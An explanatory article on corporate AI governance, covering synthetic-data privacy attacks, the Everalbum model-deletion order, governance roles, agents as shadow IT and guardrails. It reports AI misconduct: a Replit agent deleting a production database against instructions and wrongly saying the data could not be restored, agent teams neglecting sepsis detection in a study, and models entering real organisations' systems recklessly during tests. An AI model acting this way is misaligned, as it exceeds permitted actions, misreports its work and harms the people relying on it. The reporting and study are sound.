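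4. The company compares the new records with the real ones. Averages and relationships should match, but the new records shouldn't be closer to those the model trained on than to those the company set aside. If they are, the model has probably memorized some customers.

Cotton asked whether invented data would harm a model's accuracy and fairness. Ebert answered that the invented records preserve real statistical patterns. An analyst can therefore study how spending varies with age without using any actual customer's records. Whoever generates the data can also rebalance it, for instance by adding more records of women with high incomes.

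That answer is reasonable for common patterns. Rare ones are harder to reproduce because the generator has few examples to learn from, and a careful vendor may suppress unusual values to protect the people who have them. Models trained on synthetic data could then lose the most accuracy for small groups, which would make them less fair. A company can check for this by training one model on synthetic data and another on real data, then comparing their errors for each group on real records that neither model has seen.

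Her claim that nobody can re-identify synthetic data needs more qualification. A search for Scott's bakery and restaurant wouldn't find his record, because no row belongs to him. But MOSTLY AI goes further and calls synthetic data "immune" to attacks that use AI to recognize people by their habits. In research with the Vienna University of Economics and Business, it tested such an attack on browsing records. Even after the researchers replaced a third of the data points at random, the attack picked the right person out of thousands 27 percent of the time. This result is good evidence against older ways of disguising real records, but it isn't evidence that synthetic records are safe.

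Attackers can also try *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data had cancer, this would reveal the person's diagnosis. In *reconstruction*, they try to recover the record itself. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2025), Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78 and 100 percent of the outliers, the most unusual people, from the training data of several generators. Their attack needed repeated access to the generator and its privacy tests, so it wouldn't work with only a single synthetic file. Ganev has worked for Hazy, a competitor of MOSTLY AI.

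Vendors commonly test the privacy of synthetic data by measuring how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one, much as in step four. *The DCR Delusion* (2025), by Yao and colleagues, including de Montjoye of the card study, found that datasets could pass such tests and still be highly vulnerable to membership inference. MOSTLY AI itself says that synthetic data "is not automatically private by design" and has to be tested. The company uses a more sophisticated measure of distance, so the finding doesn't show that its product leaks, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on a vendor's own test.

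A stronger protection is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. For any set of possible outputs,

P(output with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. In the basic version, with ε = 1, adding somebody's record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε protects people better but usually makes the data less accurate.

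A buyer also has to ask who or what the privacy guarantee covers. Priyanshu complains in *Breaching Privacy in Real-World Synthetic Data* that most implementations don't specify whether they protect individual customers, organizations or documents. A guarantee that covers each transaction separately would give little protection to a customer with 500 transactions.

### When a company has to delete the model

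Synthetic data also can't make up for a lack of permission, since someone has to use the real records to create it. Brannon told Cotton about a company that had to delete a face recognition model as well as the data used to build it. The company was most likely Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in January 2021.

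The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos. The company also used millions of faces from those photos to develop technology that it sold to other businesses, and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those people's photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

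Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, after the older remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. Once a company has trained a model, it may no longer need the photos, so an order to delete only the photos would let it keep most of what it gained. The settlement included no fine, so the loss of the models was the main penalty.

The remedy is crude. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult, so the regulator may have to order the whole model destroyed, which can be disproportionate if only a few records were unlawful. But it gives companies a strong reason to record where their training data came from and what people agreed to, which is also a selling point for Brannon's employer, OneTrust.

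Blackman doesn't think that using people's data should always require their consent. For example, a hospital might search old patient records for a dangerous drug interaction. Some patients may be impossible to reach, and leaving out everyone who didn't reply could hide the interaction. If the hospital protects the records well, the lives it could save may outweigh the lack of consent. This is compatible with his cancer argument because asking the patient is easy in that case.

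Everalbum had no such excuse, because it could have asked its users through the app and it wanted to use their faces for a commercial product. Still, a company that benefits from overriding consent is badly placed to judge whether the benefit to others is large enough. Everalbum's managers may well have thought that better face recognition was good for everyone.

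## Who governs AI in a company, and how

When a regulator orders a company to delete a model, the whole company bears the penalty, but the order doesn't settle who inside should have stopped the project. Blackman told Cotton that senior executives, not data scientists, should answer for the harm AI does. A data scientist can calculate several fairness metrics for a credit model, but she usually can't delay the launch. Her training also probably didn't cover the legal and ethical judgment needed to choose between the metrics.

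Bonime-Blanc says the chief executive should be responsible for governing AI, with oversight from a competent board. Competent presumably means that the directors know enough to ask which systems make decisions about customers and to recognize a bad answer.

Chief executives can only deal with problems they hear about, and much of Bonime-Blanc's other advice would help them hear about more. She wants companies to change their incentives, since a product manager whose bonus depends only on the launch date loses money by reporting a fault. She recommends small teams to investigate risks as they appear. She also wants protected channels for raising concerns, so an engineer doesn't have to complain to the manager whose project is at fault.

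Brannon finds that companies are often less organized than this, with privacy, security and data offices each owning part of the problem. With a customer service chatbot, for example, the privacy office might ask whether the chatbot may use customers' records, the security office whether an outsider could extract them, and the data office whether they are accurate. All three could approve the chatbot without anyone asking whether it treats customers fairly.

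However a company divides the work, it can't pass the blame to the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

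### Blackman's procedure

Blackman would start with a *gap analysis*, in which the company lists its existing rules and review bodies, compares them with the risks its AI creates, and looks for what is missing. A bank probably has a team that checks its credit models for accuracy, so it may only need to add a fairness test to that team's work, while a retailer might have no such team. Starting with this analysis makes a company less likely to set up an ethics committee that duplicates much of its privacy office's work.

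The next step is to score each proposed use of AI for risk, so that only the high-risk ones reach a committee. Blackman considers a system high-risk if it affects people's access to the "basic goods of life". A model that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment would count. Many of these uses also fall into the EU AI Act's high-risk category, so a European company would have to identify them anyway.

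The test works well for models that make one kind of decision. It works less well when each person loses only a little, as when a sales chatbot persuades a million customers to spend ten dollars more than they meant to. It could also miss an agent that orders printer paper but has access to the company's bank account, because the danger comes from the access. The team proposing a project often supplies the answers behind its score and has a reason to make the project look harmless, so a company could have someone else check a random sample of the low scores.

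Finally, Blackman wants checks at every stage, from the first proposal to the system's use after launch. Ebert thought an early check would have spared Amazon its hiring tool. Later checks matter because conditions change. A credit model that passed its tests during a boom may perform badly in a recession.

Blackman returned to DataCamp's *DataFramed* in May 2026 to discuss his "nightmares" approach. According to the episode notes, the values of ordinary AI ethics are right but "don't get teams out of bed in the morning". Blackman wants people from several departments to pick the nightmares together, and companies to judge their success by what they avoid. That is hard to measure, because a year without a disaster might reflect good governance or good luck. A company would learn more by also counting near misses, such as wrong payments that somebody caught in time.

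### "Bob in HR"

A committee can review only the projects it hears about. Blackman's example of what it misses is "Bob in HR", an employee who pastes staff data into a chatbot. Suppose Bob uses the chatbot to summarize performance reviews. He isn't building an AI system, so he has nothing to submit for risk scoring. But he has sent confidential records to an outside company, and if the chatbot invents a criticism of someone, that criticism may affect the person's pay.

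Blackman rejects the obvious response, a ban on chatbots. A ban gives up the benefits, and employees who find the tools useful will probably keep using them where the company can't see. Samsung's experience partly supports him. According to Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Staff's AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023), the company barred such tools from its own devices and networks after employees uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT. It couldn't bar them from personal devices, so it asked staff not to enter company information there. But Samsung meant the ban to be temporary while it worked on a safer arrangement, and a short ban for that purpose is easier to defend than a permanent one.

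Blackman would rather train Bob, keep an inventory of how staff use AI, and give him somewhere to go for advice. Training should teach him which records he must never paste and why he has to check the summaries. The inventory would reveal that HR wants a summarizing tool, so the company could buy one under a contract that stops the provider from reusing the data. The route to advice is for cases that the training didn't foresee, such as whether removing the names from the reviews is enough. (It often isn't, since a colleague may recognize the only engineer in the Oslo office.)

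Each of these depends on Bob's cooperation. He won't add his chatbot to the inventory if he expects a reprimand, and he will stop asking for advice if it takes three weeks. A company can rely less on him by giving staff a closed environment where they can experiment. The DataCamp notes to Cotton's March 2026 interview with Danielle Crop, a former chief data officer of American Express, include questions about whether a company's agents run in a "secured, ring-fenced environment" and how much data the company should share with them.

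### Why committees can't keep up with agents

*Shadow IT* is technology that employees use without the IT department's approval. In his March 2026 interview, Christiaens argues that AI agents are the new shadow IT. Bob's chatbot is already shadow IT, but an agent working through his account could also edit the staff records or email them to someone. The agent's actions would also be harder to trace, because the logs might show only that Bob's account made the change.

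Tracing becomes harder still when agents work together. The notes to DataFramed's *From AI Governance to AI Enablement with Stijn Christiaens* (2026) mention "agent-to-agent provenance", a record of what passed from one agent to another. If one agent summarizes a complaint, another decides on a refund and a third pays it, the company needs that record to find out which one made a mistake. The notes also include the question of whether legal, security, IT, data or a new AI role should lead, so the split that Brannon described in December 2025 was still unresolved three months later.

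Brannon argues that review committees are too slow for AI agents. Companies set up these committees when they had a few AI projects a year, each with a fixed purpose they could write down. An agent chooses new actions as it works, so the description the committee approved may not cover what the agent does the following week. To use invented numbers, a committee might review 24 projects a year, while a hundred agents taking 50 steps each would take 5,000 steps a day.

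Brannon supported this with a forecast of a billion agents, probably from the market researcher IDC, which predicted 1.3 billion by 2028 in research that Microsoft sponsored. The figure deserves little weight, because Microsoft sells tools for building agents and the total depends heavily on what counts as an agent. But Brannon's argument doesn't rely on it, since even a hundred agents would overwhelm the committee.

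His remedy starts with default limits that apply to every agent, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company. Such preset limits on what an AI system may say, access or do are called *guardrails*. Software then monitors the agents continuously, which replaces a single review before launch.

People would approve recurring patterns, each a combination of data, action and purpose. For instance, a company might let agents read a customer's order history (the data) and pay a refund of up to $100 (the action) to settle a complaint (the purpose). Any agent could then do this without a new review. An agent that used the same order history to choose advertisements would need separate approval, because the purpose is different. A person would have to confirm each destructive step, such as deleting records.

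Approving patterns is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but software can observe data and actions much more easily than purposes. An agent might label a payment "complaint settlement" when nobody had complained. Harmless steps can also add up. For example, 10,000 refunds of $100 cost a million dollars, so the company would need limits on totals as well as on single steps.

Human confirmation has a different weakness, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them. Cotton discussed this kind of trade-off with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in May 2026. The DataCamp notes include the question of which work can tolerate an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 refunds a day would get 100 of them wrong. That might be acceptable if customers can easily report a wrong refund, but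 not if the agent is deleting accounts. Brannon's plan to require confirmation only for destructive steps follows the same logic, and it keeps requests few enough for somebody to read.

### The deleted database

Brannon's example of a destructive step was an AI agent that deleted a company's production database, the live one its users depend on. This was almost certainly the accident that Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, described in public posts in July 2025. Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which makes coding tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

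The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company started automatically separating development databases from live ones, and worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The accident supports Brannon's first and last proposals. Lemkin told the agent to stop making changes, but nothing in the system enforced that instruction. A guardrail outside the agent would have blocked the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning, and a request for confirmation would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse. But Replit's main remedy was a separation that software engineers had recommended for decades before agents existed, and a company can adopt it without buying a governance product.

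### The dispute over tools

Blackman thinks governance software gives companies a false sense of security. A program can show that every team has completed its risk form, but not whether the team answered honestly or whether the use was a good idea, so a manager may wrongly believe the risks are under control. Brannon, whose company sells such software, wants to automate information gathering. Cotton has also interviewed Jeremy Epling of Vanta, which sells software for automating compliance work.

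Brannon and Blackman disagree less than they seem to. Software that scans a company's accounts can find agents that an employee forgot to report and list the data each one uses, probably better than an annual questionnaire can. But somebody with the authority to say no still has to decide whether an agent should be reading performance reviews at all. Brannon is convincing about finding agents and Blackman about deciding what they should do, though Blackman's firm sells advice on those decisions.

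They also differ over the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and accountability.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect.
- **Measure** means testing and tracking the risks.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first, and doing so.

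Blackman thinks NIST's framework is sound but too demanding for most firms. Its four functions break down into 72 outcomes, which a large bank could assign to an existing risk department but a company with 40 employees could not. But NIST lets organizations choose the parts that suit them, so his objection applies mainly to firms that try to adopt everything at once.

Brannon values NIST for its credibility. A privacy officer who wants money for testing will more easily persuade the finance director with a government framework than with her own list, and customers may recognize the name. But NIST doesn't certify that companies follow the framework, so a company can advertise that it "aligns with NIST" after doing very little. That would create the false sense of security that Blackman dislikes in software.

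### Can agents approve other agents?

Brannon expects agents to take over some approvals too, because people can't keep up with the volume. The best available test of something similar gave discouraging results. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 invented patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished programs on another 100 invented patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending no more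 than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both. Catching 95 percent of the cases means treating at least 27 people, which costs $108,000, and discharging the other 73 costs another $36,500. The average cost per person is then $1,445, even if the program treats nobody unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money, and the researchers measured which they favored.

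Each team had eight coding agents and a project manager agent that divided the work into eight parts. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Among 28 sick patients, they would miss 16 or 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest.

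The researchers then tried having agents approve each other's work, so a coding agent couldn't finish its part until a reviewer accepted it. In different versions, the reviewer was another coder, the manager, or a separate agent assigned to that coder. Some reviewers had instructions to look specifically for safety problems in the whole system. None of these versions reliably closed the gap.

Appointing one agent as safety lead worked much better. It was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write down safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of the gain was left after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent tested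 the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

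Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that teams did worse largely because their members were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, psychologists' term for bystanders who each leave it to somebody else to help. An agent that stays within its assigned part is following instructions, which companies generally want, but nobody had assigned the safety of the whole program. The document seems to have helped in another way, by making the agents more cautious about their own parts.

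The pattern was weaker in other tasks. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The lead and document together again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. With one older model, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Bonime-Blanc's protected channels are based on a similar idea, that a warning shouldn't have to go through the person whose project it would delay.

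This study is good evidence against assuming that a second agent will catch what the first one missed, but weaker evidence against Brannon's plan. The reviewers had to judge whether a complicated program was safe, whereas an approving agent in his system might only have to check whether a refund matches a pattern that people have already accepted. The reviewers also ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed, so they may have missed the same problems, and the study included no other company's models. Still, in the arrangement that worked, one identifiable party was in charge of safety and had enough power to act, which is close to what Blackman and Bonime-Blanc want among people.

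### Did the first disaster bring a rush to governance?

In early 2026 Bonime-Blanc predicted that companies would rush to adopt AI governance after a first AI disaster. Later that year, several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic described four cases involving its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

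By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers doubt that it can act, because the AI Act has a research exemption that may cover such tests.

That is more like scrutiny of a few developers than a general rush. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems just before the first of Anthropic's disclosures, so the delay wasn't a reaction to them. The incidents haven't brought those duties forward either, and an insurer with a claims chatbot faces little more legal pressure than before.

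Bonime-Blanc could reply that the incidents weren't the disaster she meant. That may be fair, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because any event that doesn't cause a rush can be dismissed as too small. The incidents are more useful as a warning about ordinary controls. As with Lemkin's database, the people in charge relied on a barrier that wasn't there. A board could ask who checks that the company's own test systems are cut off from the internet.
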